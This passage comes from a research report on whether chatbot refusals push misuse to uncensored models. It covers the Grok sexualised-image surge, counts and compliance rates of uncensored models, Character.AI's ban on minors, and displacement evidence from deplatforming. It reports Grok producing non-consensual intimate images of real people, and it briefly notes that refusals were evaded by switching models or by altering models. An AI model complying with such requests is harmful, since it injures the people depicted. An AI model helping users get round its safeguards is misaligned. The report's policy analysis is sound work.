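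An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a team member reviewed each one. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent of all the conversations studied, the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person pictured, so they may have consented. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 percent. Another 1,436 conversations had missing images, and X may have deleted some of these images for being abusive. Even if all of them had been abusive, the share would have been under 6 percent.

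The 65 percent and 3 percent figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. A picture of an imaginary woman in a swimsuit on a beach counts towards the 65 percent but not the 3 percent, which requires a real person and an explicit request. One study counted images and the other counted conversations. The users had also changed, because only subscribers could now make images through Grok's account. Fontana and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

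Comparing figures for images of any kind is more informative, because it doesn't depend on what counts as sexual. Around New Year, at least a quarter of the messages to Grok that Bouchaud sampled asked for an image. In February and March, only 2.5 percent of conversations contained one. The gap suggests that Grok's account was making far fewer images overall, which agrees with the sharp drop that Conger and colleagues saw after the paywall. It doesn't show that people had stopped asking, because the first figure measures requests and the second measures results.

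The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the five weeks they studied. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the people shown had not consented.

### What caused the surge?

Weak safeguards were only one of several unusual features of the episode, and they cannot explain its timing. None of the investigators reports that xAI loosened Grok's safeguards on 31 December. The change that day was publicity from the network's owner. Users also copied one another. CIR collected about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January, and more than half used similar or repeated wording. Its keyword search would make the requests look more alike than they were, but many were almost identical.

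Price also mattered. From 9 January to 14 January, subscribers could still ask Grok's account for the same pictures, but the number of images fell steeply. Many users were evidently unwilling to pay for them or to link a bank card to their requests. Some may have moved to Grok's free website, where nobody counted the images.

Grok's pictures also had an audience. Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of replies tagging Grok were under someone else's post, so the person in a photo would often see what Grok had done to it. CIR found that requests about men often aimed to humiliate them, for example by making them fat or dressing them as clowns. A private nudify site is of little use to someone who wants the victim and a crowd to see the picture. Part of the surge therefore probably came from a demand for public harassment that those sites had never met.

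The best evidence that safeguards mattered comes from Grok's competitors. ChatGPT and Google's image tool, Nano Banana, also reached very large audiences, but according to CIR, both had basic safeguards and were far less visibly abused. ChatGPT refused when Bloomberg asked it to put real people into sexualised clothing. The comparison is imperfect because neither product posts its pictures on a social network, so abuse could have gone unnoticed. But even with the publicity of a social network, Grok could hardly have produced millions of sexualised images if it had refused most requests for them.

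### Casual users and a large audience

Many of the people who made these images look like casual misusers. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 different users, not a small group of obsessives. Most of them could have found a nudify site with a simple search. Some no doubt already had, but the speed of the surge suggests that many others were willing to digitally undress a stranger only if they didn't have to look for a tool. Concentrating use in a few well-moderated products is supposed to hold back this kind of demand, which appeared within days once a familiar product stopped blocking it.

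A small share of users committed much of the abuse that remained after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine users for 20 percent. This pattern is consistent with the paywall having deterred casual users but not determined ones. However, nobody measured concentration in the same way before the restrictions, and CIR found that prolific accounts were already responsible for much of the abuse in early January.

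The episode is weaker evidence about other kinds of misuse. Grok produced a finished picture from one sentence, whereas someone who gets instructions for a weapon still has to build it. Casual demand for fake nudes may also be much greater than for help with violence.

Grok also shows how a large audience multiplies the harm from poor moderation. Vergnolle cites an estimate that it had 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. According to internal documents Vergnolle also cites, its safety team had two or three people for most of that year. If one user in 1,000 asked for an abusive image, that would be 83,500 people, nearly as many as on a specialised site with 100,000 visitors who all came for that purpose. About 8,400 of them would succeed if Grok blocked 90 percent of these requests, compared with about 75,000 if it blocked 10 percent.

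Grok's size may also have shielded it from the app stores. Engadget reported that Apple and Google had removed other nudify apps but were still offering Grok in late January, although 28 women's groups and other organisations had asked them to act. But X could cut the output of its most prolific public source within two weeks of the surge by changing one account. When the EU's ban took effect almost a year later, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most popular nudify sites in Germany and Italy.

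## How many people use uncensored models, and for what?

A rough estimate is that uncensored chatbots have between 1 and 3 percent as many users as ChatGPT, though nobody has counted them directly. Sexual or romantic fiction seems to be the most common use. The number of people who seek out AI that rarely refuses affects both the first-choice share and the displacement rate.

### How often uncensored models comply

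Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five ordinary open-weight ones. On average, the uncensored models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the ordinary models with 19.2 percent. Without one poorly trained model that complied with 39 percent, the ordinary models averaged about 14 percent.

The requests ranged from fraud to election disinformation, and some concerned rules that exist only in China or the European Union. When asked for harmful instructions, such as scripts for tricking people out of their passwords, the ordinary models almost never complied, while the uncensored ones complied more than 75 percent of the time.

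*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with different requests. The 84 uncensored models tested answered 69 percent of the requests, compared with 23 percent for the 22 other models.

Neither study checked whether the answers would work in practice. The most common size among the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's study was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good gaming computer. A model of that size may answer almost any question but get many of the answers wrong.

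### Counting the models

Most counts of uncensored models are based on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Each model there has a repository, a page that holds its files. Sokhansanj published a count in September 2025, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) later reported a larger one. NPR, the American public radio network, published another in May 2026, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

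| Count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to 2025 | models without adequate safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | to September 2025 | repositories with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | altered models, copies of them and some datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | models altered by one common method | over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

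These totals include many duplicates. Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found were original uncensored models. Most of the rest were compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers. About 89 original models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, once new software had automated the alterations. The increase therefore shows that uncensored models became easier to make, but not by itself that more people wanted them.

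Uncensored models are also a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the site had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, so the 12,360 are less than half a percent of the total. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were a similar share of the roughly 2 million models on the site six months earlier, although the two searches used different methods.

### Why downloads are not users

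Sokhansanj's repositories had a total of 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. One ordinary model of modest size, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million.

Five accounts supplied 60.6 percent of the downloads of uncensored models, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, but this must be a mistake, because the top 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65 accounts, and the top 20 already exceed 60 percent. Hugging Face could therefore make uncensored models much harder to find by acting against a few accounts, at least for a while. One of the three accounts that made the largest number of compressed copies disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the account's models remained elsewhere.

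Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. That is about four times Sokhansanj's figure of 43 million, mainly because they counted any model without adequate safeguards, even if nobody had altered it. The ten most popular models account for 85 million of these downloads. The most popular is Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation and that people use for many kinds of ordinary work. Sokhansanj's figure is therefore a better guide to the demand for uncensored models.

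Even so, far fewer than 43 million people probably made those downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely developers use open models, warns that bots, repeat downloads and automated software tests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. Someone who rents computers online may download the same model again for each new machine. Other people try a model once out of curiosity, and researchers download dozens to test them. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

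Download counts can also understate use, because a website can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can get models from other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

Most software built on uncensored models seems to have few users. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark, or an average of seven each. A single AI agent called OpenClaw collected 68,000 stars within weeks in early 2026, according to Moore.

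Developers published about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the number of models jumped and around the time that a popular program for running models at home improved. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation matters more than the number of models available. If so, a few uncensored models that are easy to install could weaken the protection from market concentration more than thousands that only experts can run.

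### Websites that need no technical skill

Many people use uncensored chatbots through websites, without installing anything. One of the largest is Janitor AI, where users talk to characters that other users have written. It has 2.5 million daily users, according to Forbes.

Toolbit, a directory of AI tools, lists Janitor AI's traffic as 96.5 million visits a month around October 2025. Plisio's *Janitor AI Explained*, a company blog post, cites an estimate of 149 million for March 2026 from the web analytics firm Semrush. Both sources are weak, but they fit Forbes's figure, since 2.5 million people visiting once or twice a day would make 75 to 150 million visits a month. If the March estimate is right, Janitor AI had nearly half as many visits that month as Grok's website.

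Uncensored AI sites were already popular in January 2024, when Moore's ranking of the 50 most visited AI websites included eight that offered AI companions. Six of the eight advertised themselves as uncensored. About three-quarters of the traffic to the uncensored sites came from phones, although almost none of these sites had an app, so their users evidently didn't need an app store to reach them.

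The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, estimated that people in Britain make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 AI companion sites, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Not all of these sites are uncensored.

Some uncensored websites use models that have safeguards. Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023) reported that Janitor AI used ChatGPT when it first became popular that year. Its founder, Jan Zoltkowski, told Fortune that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model for companions. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that offered uncensored models, and 71 percent of them also offered models with safeguards. Some requests on these sites therefore reach a model that may refuse them.

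Offering uncensored and ordinary models on the same service also makes it easier to get around a refusal. Venice.ai, a commercial service, offers 144 models, including uncensored ones and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one model refuses a request, the customer can switch to another without leaving the service. Larger marketplaces have mostly avoided uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025, so the heavy roleplay traffic there must have gone almost entirely to ordinary models.

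### A rough comparison with ChatGPT

The figures for downloads and for Janitor AI allow a rough estimate of how many people use uncensored chatbots, if one is willing to guess at the missing numbers:

| Group | Starting figure | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who download models | 43.1 million downloads | 5 to 50 downloads each | 0.9 to 8.6 million |
| Janitor AI users | 2.5 million a day | 2 to 5 times as many in a month | 5 to 12.5 million |
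| Users of other uncensored chat sites | no reliable count | as many as Janitor AI | 5 to 12.5 million |
| Total | | | about 11 to 34 million |

The total is between 1 and 3 percent of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users.

The true figure could easily lie outside this range. The downloads built up over several years, and many of the people who downloaded the models have presumably stopped using them. Some people also belong to more than one group. On the other hand, the download data end in September 2025, before the jump in new models, and leave out other distribution sites. The estimate covers only chatbots, so it excludes visitors to nudify websites.

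A small share of users could still make a large share of harmful attempts. If 2 percent of users chose uncensored chatbots and 98 percent chose moderated ones, the 2 percent would have to make 49 times as many harmful attempts per person to account for half the total. That seems unlikely for misuse as a whole, since so much of the use of uncensored chatbots is fiction. It is more plausible for a specialised crime such as writing malicious software, which hardly any ordinary chatbot users attempt.

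### What people want from them

No representative survey appears to have asked the users of uncensored models why they chose them. The best substitute is what developers advertise. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for stated purposes, and many models had more than one:

| Stated purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
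| Sexual roleplay | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Sex is even more prominent on the websites. Of the 52 web applications, 37 offered sexual roleplay and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One user Forbes interviewed, who goes by Cookie, writes slow-burning and often explicit fantasy romances on Janitor AI while their daughter is asleep. Refusing to write these stories would not prevent any obvious harm.

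Of the 1,643 programs on GitHub, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and 16 percent processed documents. Fewer than 6 percent were for sexual roleplay or storytelling.

10a Labs classified a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. That share is doubtful, because an AI model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals examine 229 similar programs, and the professionals judged only 14 (6 percent) malicious. All 14 were for sexual roleplay or storytelling, which Lin and colleagues counted as malicious in itself. Hacking tools could have become more common by the time of 10a Labs' later search, but the difference is too large to trust the 25 percent figure.

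Security researchers have a legitimate use for uncensored models because they need to think like attackers. Police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Other people turn to them because they are tired of chatbots that refuse innocent questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for altering models, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable and that this stifles intellectual life. He also fears that if the public lost access to unrestricted models, the powerful would keep theirs.

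Privacy is a good reason to run a model on one's own computer, but people who leave a large provider for a small website to avoid being monitored may end up with less privacy than before. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a companion site that told users their conversations were encrypted, even though its developer could read every message and see every photo.

Evidence that people use uncensored models for serious crime is mostly anecdotal. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. About 20 advertised applications, and in the rest, experienced users taught others how to build their own. The researchers searched for particular model names, so they would have missed any listing that did not include one.

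NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, another person who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and a member recommended software for altering models. The second case shows how displacement might happen in practice, although the person had to know which forum to ask.

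### Character.AI's ban on minors

The clearest case of people moving to less strictly moderated chatbots because of a rule change involves Character.AI, a large roleplay service. In 2025 it stopped minors from talking to its characters, after several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself.

Teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers went there to recruit them. One developer told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people were leaving Character.AI and that it would be stupid not to take advantage. He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Many of the small sites checked users' ages only with a tickbox.

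Minh Luong, the most successful of the developers interviewed, ran the site OpenCharacter alone from London. He gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said they came from Character.AI communities almost immediately. The site later grew to 100,000 users. It let users connect models without safeguards, and Luong found some of the conversations he read quite disturbing.

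This is hard to turn into a displacement rate. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reported in December that Character.AI has an estimated 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Even if every OpenCharacter user had been a minor who left Character.AI, they would have equaled less than 5 percent of those minors. But dozens of other small sites were competing for the same people, and some people went to the big uncensored services instead. The Bureau interviewed developers who had gained users, and nobody counted the teenagers who stopped altogether.

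The teenagers also had a stronger reason to look for another product than someone whose chatbot refuses a single request, because they had lost a whole product and often a character they were attached to. They hardly had to search, because the developers promoted their products to them directly. Not knowing about looser products protects people only while those products' developers stay hard to find, and these developers could reach thousands of people with a few comments and a small advertising budget.

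Some small sites do some moderation. A couple in Romania who run a roleplay app read the flagged conversations themselves and have raised the minimum age from 13 to 16. But the husband, Rudolf Fancsiki, said stronger age checks would drive users away. A small site that depends on people who left a stricter site has little reason to copy that site's rules.

A larger migration may follow if Character.AI shuts down. The company announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. Its service was still running at the time, but the company will close it if no bidder offers to keep it going, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Adults as well as teenagers would then have to find another chatbot or stop using one.

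## Where do people go when they are refused or shut out?

No published study appears to have followed people after a chatbot refused them. The closest evidence on how many would move to a substitute comes from other online services that people were shut out of, such as forums that Reddit banned, a social network that lost its web host, pornography sites that began checking ages and websites that the Chinese government blocked. In some cases fewer than one person in five moved to a substitute, while in others people used substitutes so much that their total activity barely fell.

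### Reddit's bans

Reddit hosts a huge number of user-run forums. In June 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing overweight people that had more than 150,000 subscribers, and in August it closed a violently racist one. Members kept their accounts and could still post in Reddit's other forums.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared 22,211 regular users of r/fatpeoplehate with similar users of other forums. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, 21 percent of its users stopped posting on the site, against 10 percent of the comparison group. Among those who stayed, the use of hateful words fell by 91 percent relative to the comparison users. The equivalent drop was 81 percent for users of a racist forum that Reddit also banned. Members started copycat forums, but Reddit banned some and the rest died out within weeks. The researchers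 found no significant rise in hate speech in the forums where former members became more active.

These figures overstate how much people changed, because they include what members had written inside the banned forums. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only comments in the rest of Reddit. After Reddit banned about 2,000 forums at once in June 2020, members of those forums used about 20 percent fewer slurs elsewhere on the site. The most active members also wrote 10 percent more comments there, so many of them evidently moved some of their activity to other forums on Reddit.

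After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, some people left for Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with very little moderation. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames there, equal to 7 percent of the regular users they had studied. They concluded that the ban probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful. That conclusion seems too pessimistic unless a great many others moved under new names.

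### How many followed their forum to a new site

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many Reddit users moved to Voat after a ban, including those who changed their usernames. The estimate combines matching usernames with the unusual rise in new Voat users after each ban. Only 4 percent of r/fatpeoplehate users left Reddit altogether for Voat, compared with 32 percent of users of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in 2018.

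The displacement rate should also include people who joined Voat but kept using Reddit, since they too found a place for what Reddit had banned. Including them raises it to about 19 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and between 70 and 75 percent for the QAnon forum.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit forums whose leaders set up their own websites. One was r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The other was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The number of usernames found on both the old forum and the new site gives a minimum for how many people moved. The total number of people posting on the new site gives a rough maximum, which assumes they all came from the old forum.

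| Forum | People posting before the ban | Share who joined the new site |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 70,739 | about 19% |
| r/GreatAwakening (QAnon) | 24,569 | about 70–75% |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2–13% |
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 11–48% |

None of these figures includes people who read the new site without posting.

Monti and colleagues suggest that r/fatpeoplehate was a casual pastime for many of its users, whereas QAnon mattered more to its followers. But the QAnon users also had an easier move. In 2015 Voat was tiny, and the rush of new users crashed its servers. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) points out that by 2018 Voat was much larger and already had several QAnon forums. The gap between 19 and over 70 percent therefore probably reflects both how much people cared and how good the substitute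 was.

### Fewer people, almost as many posts

A ban can look more effective when measured by the number of people posting than by how much they post. In the four months before the r/Incels ban, 18,088 people wrote about 358,000 posts and comments there. In the four months after it, 2,270 people wrote about 411,000 on the new site. For r/The_Donald, the number of people fell by half, but the number of posts fell by only a tenth, from 2.95 million to 2.67 million.

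Horta Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless report that daily posts dropped by 73 percent for r/Incels and 55 percent for r/The_Donald. They measured the sudden change at the move against the earlier trend, and r/Incels had been growing quickly. Posting on the Trump site also climbed in later weeks, especially after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Both results are correct, but the totals better show how much activity survived. The new sites attracted fewer newcomers than the old forums, which may have limited their growth.

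The people who moved had already been unusually active, while occasional posters tended to drop away. Those whom the researchers could match by username had written an average of 127 posts each on r/The_Donald, compared with 37 for all its users. For r/Incels the averages were 320 and 20. After the move, these people typically posted less than before.

The displacement rate in AI is also a share of attempts, so it could stay high even if refusals put off most users.

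### How the people who moved changed

People generally became more hostile on the new sites. Among users whom Monti and colleagues could match, the share of toxic comments rose from 21 to 30 percent for the QAnon group and from 29 to 36 percent for r/fatpeoplehate. On the Trump site, toxic posts about favourite targets such as Democrats and "leftists" became about 40 percent more common just after the move, then slowly declined. Toxicity did not change significantly on the Incels site.

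Some of this hostility came back to Reddit. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) paired people who used both Reddit and a new site with people who used only Reddit and whose earlier behaviour was similar. After the bans, toxicity on Reddit rose more among those who used both, by an extra 20 to 41 percent depending on the forum. Even with this matching, people who were already becoming angrier may have been more likely to join the new site.

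Newcomers can also change the site that receives them. Tomašević and colleagues studied six of Voat's general-interest forums, on subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. Active users in these forums peaked at 11,267 just after the 2015 ban and later settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Average toxicity doubled between late 2015 and mid-2018, although few newcomers became central members. The study cannot show that the bans caused this, since Voat's loose rules could have produced the same result more slowly.

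An AI user who moves to an uncensored model may not become more hostile, because there may be no crowd to impress. But providers such as OpenAI, which reported the Florida man to the FBI, can no longer see what the user does there.

### Closing a site that was already on the fringe

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right, with about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had agreed to let the research company Nielsen track their devices. These data cover reading, which most of the Reddit studies could not observe, as well as posting.

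One study compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks. While Parler was offline, its users' chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, relative to the comparison group. Their use of fringe networks as a whole, including Parler, did not change significantly.

The weeks after the Capitol attack were not typical, and Parler's users had already sought out a lightly moderated network once. They are more like users of an uncensored chatbot that has shut down than like most ChatGPT users, who have never looked for a less moderated product.

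The closure of MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fake pornography of real people, had a less clear effect. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that an essential service provider had dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened next on the message board 4chan and two pornography forums they don't name.

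They used a method called a synthetic control. For each section devoted to fakes, they took other sections of the same site, such as those for ordinary pornography, and combined them so that the mixture matched the fakes section's activity before the law passed. The mixture then served as an estimate of what would have happened without the law and the closure. Over the next five months, the results were:

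| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|
| First forum, AI and other fakes | +737 | yes |
| Second forum, AI-generated | +103 | yes |
| Second forum, fakes | +17 | no |
| Second forum, celebrities | −65 | no |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | probably |

The 4chan result is less certain because the site had only nine usable comparison sections and had been offline for eleven days just before the vote. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86 percent asked for a fake sexual image of someone, often a classmate, colleague or girlfriend.

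Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure mainly moved the activity elsewhere. Their data show that it grew elsewhere, but they did not follow any MrDeepfakes users, and the growth looks too large to have come from those users alone. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 134 posts a week over its seven years, whereas the first forum alone gained 737. That forum's growth also began in mid-March, before the vote. Better AI tools and the publicity around the law may have contributed.

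The study is evidence that the law's passage did not deter people, but it is weaker evidence about enforcement, because its data end in September 2025 and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process the law requires. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, an earlier warning that bans might push people to other sites.

### Age checks on pornography sites

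Age checks on pornography sites are a closer parallel to chatbots than forum bans are, because people watching pornography don't need a community and can switch sites on their own. Since 2023, many American states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, one of the largest, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, while some of its rivals ignored the laws.

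*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to compare Google searches in states with age-verification laws with searches elsewhere. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be somewhere else, were up 24 percent.

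A great many people clearly switched sites. The fall and the rise do not cancel out exactly, because the two sites started from different numbers of searches and searches do not measure visits directly. The data also do not distinguish children, whom the laws were meant to stop, from adults who did not want to show identification.

Something similar happened in Britain after its own age checks began in July 2025. The Washington Post examined 90 of the most visited pornography sites that August and found that 14 had no checks. British traffic to all 14 had risen.

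Most of these visitors were probably less devoted to one site than QAnon followers were to their forum. They moved because the substitutes were free, familiar and almost identical.

### Losing a habit and never acquiring one

Two studies of internet censorship in China suggest that people react differently to losing something they use than to being offered something they have never had.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that opened blocked websites. Nearly half did not use it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Students who also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended. The Americans whom economists paid to try Bing behaved similarly.

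In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied what happened when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Many people on the mainland used Instagram every day, and millions of them obtained VPNs to keep using it. The VPNs also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked, and many went on to join Twitter and Facebook. People who had shown little interest in politics began following activists and reading previously blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

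The two groups differed in other ways, since one was made up of students at elite universities and the other of Instagram users all over the country. But the contrast is large, and it is the opposite of what you would expect from the effort involved, since the students were given the tool and mostly ignored it, while the Instagram users had to find one themselves.

If chatbot users behave similarly, few will look for alternatives when a product has always refused a request, but many more will when it takes away something they already enjoy, as happened when Character.AI stopped minors from talking to its characters.

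### What criminologists have counted

Criminologists have argued for decades over whether making a crime harder merely moves it to another street, time or method. In *Displacement*, Hesseling (1994) reviewed 55 studies of this question. Twenty-two found no displacement, and the other 33 found that some, but not all, of the prevented crime had moved.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures such as better lighting and security cameras. Of the 574 checks for displacement in these evaluations, 26 percent found it, and 27 percent found the opposite, that crime also fell in places or categories the measure had not targeted. Where the evaluations gave enough data to compare the two, displacement was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

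The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any displacement, however small, so it does not measure how many individual crimes moved. Evaluators can also miss crimes that move somewhere they did not look.

These reviews are good evidence that people who want to do harm don't always find another way. They are weaker evidence about how many would find one online. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn which houses are empty, but a person refused by a chatbot can open another website in seconds.

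### Do casual users stop while committed ones move?

The idea holds up fairly well for individuals. The people who followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels to new sites had been far more active than the average member. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) also found that users of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate were more likely to move if their posts had been more toxic and emotional and if they took part in fewer other forums. Having talked to people who had already moved made no significant difference. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers did not recover all the attention they had lost, which suggests that audiences drift away too.

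How strongly people feel is a less reliable guide to whether whole groups will move. Members of r/Incels shared an ideology and had a new website almost at once, yet at most 13 percent of them posted there. Pornography viewers had no cause to defend, and many switched within months. How easily people can find a good substitute seems to matter about as much as how strongly they feel.

Chatbot users resemble pornography viewers in that each of them can move alone and get what they want immediately. Reddit's users needed others to move too, so their displacement rates may underestimate the rates for AI. But most people can name several pornography sites and probably no uncensored chatbot. A refusal also takes away much less than a ban, which should make people less likely to settle elsewhere. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, a lightly moderated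 rival to Twitter. Those whom Twitter had banned were more active on Gettr, and more likely to stay, than similar users who still had Twitter accounts.

The number of blocked attempts that continue elsewhere can depend heavily on whether people know of a substitute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot blocks 100 harmful attempts, 90 casual and ten determined. If 20 percent of the casual attempts and 70 percent of the determined ones move to a less careful product, 25 continue. If uncensored chatbots became so familiar that half of the casual attempts moved, 52 would continue, even if the determined users behaved as before.

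## Has harm risen when other markets broke up?

When a dominant service disappears, a new leader may take over, or many smaller sellers may divide its customers between them, which is called *fragmentation*. If other markets became more harmful after breaking up, the AI market might too. In the cases below, the clearest recurring effect is that police lost information, but direct measurements of harm are rare.

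### The case for a monopoly in something harmful

*Defense of Organized Crime* (1972), by the economist James Buchanan, partly defends monopoly in crime. One advantage he saw is that police can watch and control a few criminal groups more cheaply than many. The better-known argument is that a monopolist sells less, at a higher price, than competing firms would. Economists usually object to monopoly for this reason, but selling less is an advantage if the product does harm.

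Suppose that people would buy 100 − P units of an illegal drug at a price of P dollars, and that each unit costs $20 to supply. A monopolist earns most by selling 40 units at $60, for a profit of 40 × $40 = $1,600. Perfect competition would push the price down to $20, and people would buy 80 units, twice as many. In between, if each of n sellers decides how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given, total sales are 80 × n ÷ (n + 1):

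| Sellers | Units sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60 |
| 2 | 53 | $47 |
| 3 | 60 | $40 |
| 10 | 73 | $27 |
| Very many | 80 | $20 |

In this model, splitting a monopoly into three large firms increases harm as much as all later fragmentation combined.

Some economists even asked whether the public should encourage criminal monopolies. Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, examined that proposal for crimes such as illegal gambling, taking into account that police often supply what the criminals need. A monopolist with large profits can presumably pay larger bribes, which would weaken Buchanan's point about cheaper policing.

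Criminal monopolies may also be rare. A gang can shut out competitors by force only if it knows where and when to find them, and most illegal markets have no fixed place or hours.

### One owner who takes the blame

A single boss may also have reasons to restrain the people under him. *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* uses declassified FBI reports to explain how the American Mafia handled violent disputes. A killing drew police attention to the whole group, but the member responsible bore only part of the consequences, so each member was too ready to use violence. To restrain them, the Mafia used a hierarchy of bosses and an internal court system.

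Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. If every member of a criminal cartel is allowed to punish cheats violently, one mistaken killing can start a war among all of them. The members are safer if they give that power to one boss, although the boss can then abuse it.

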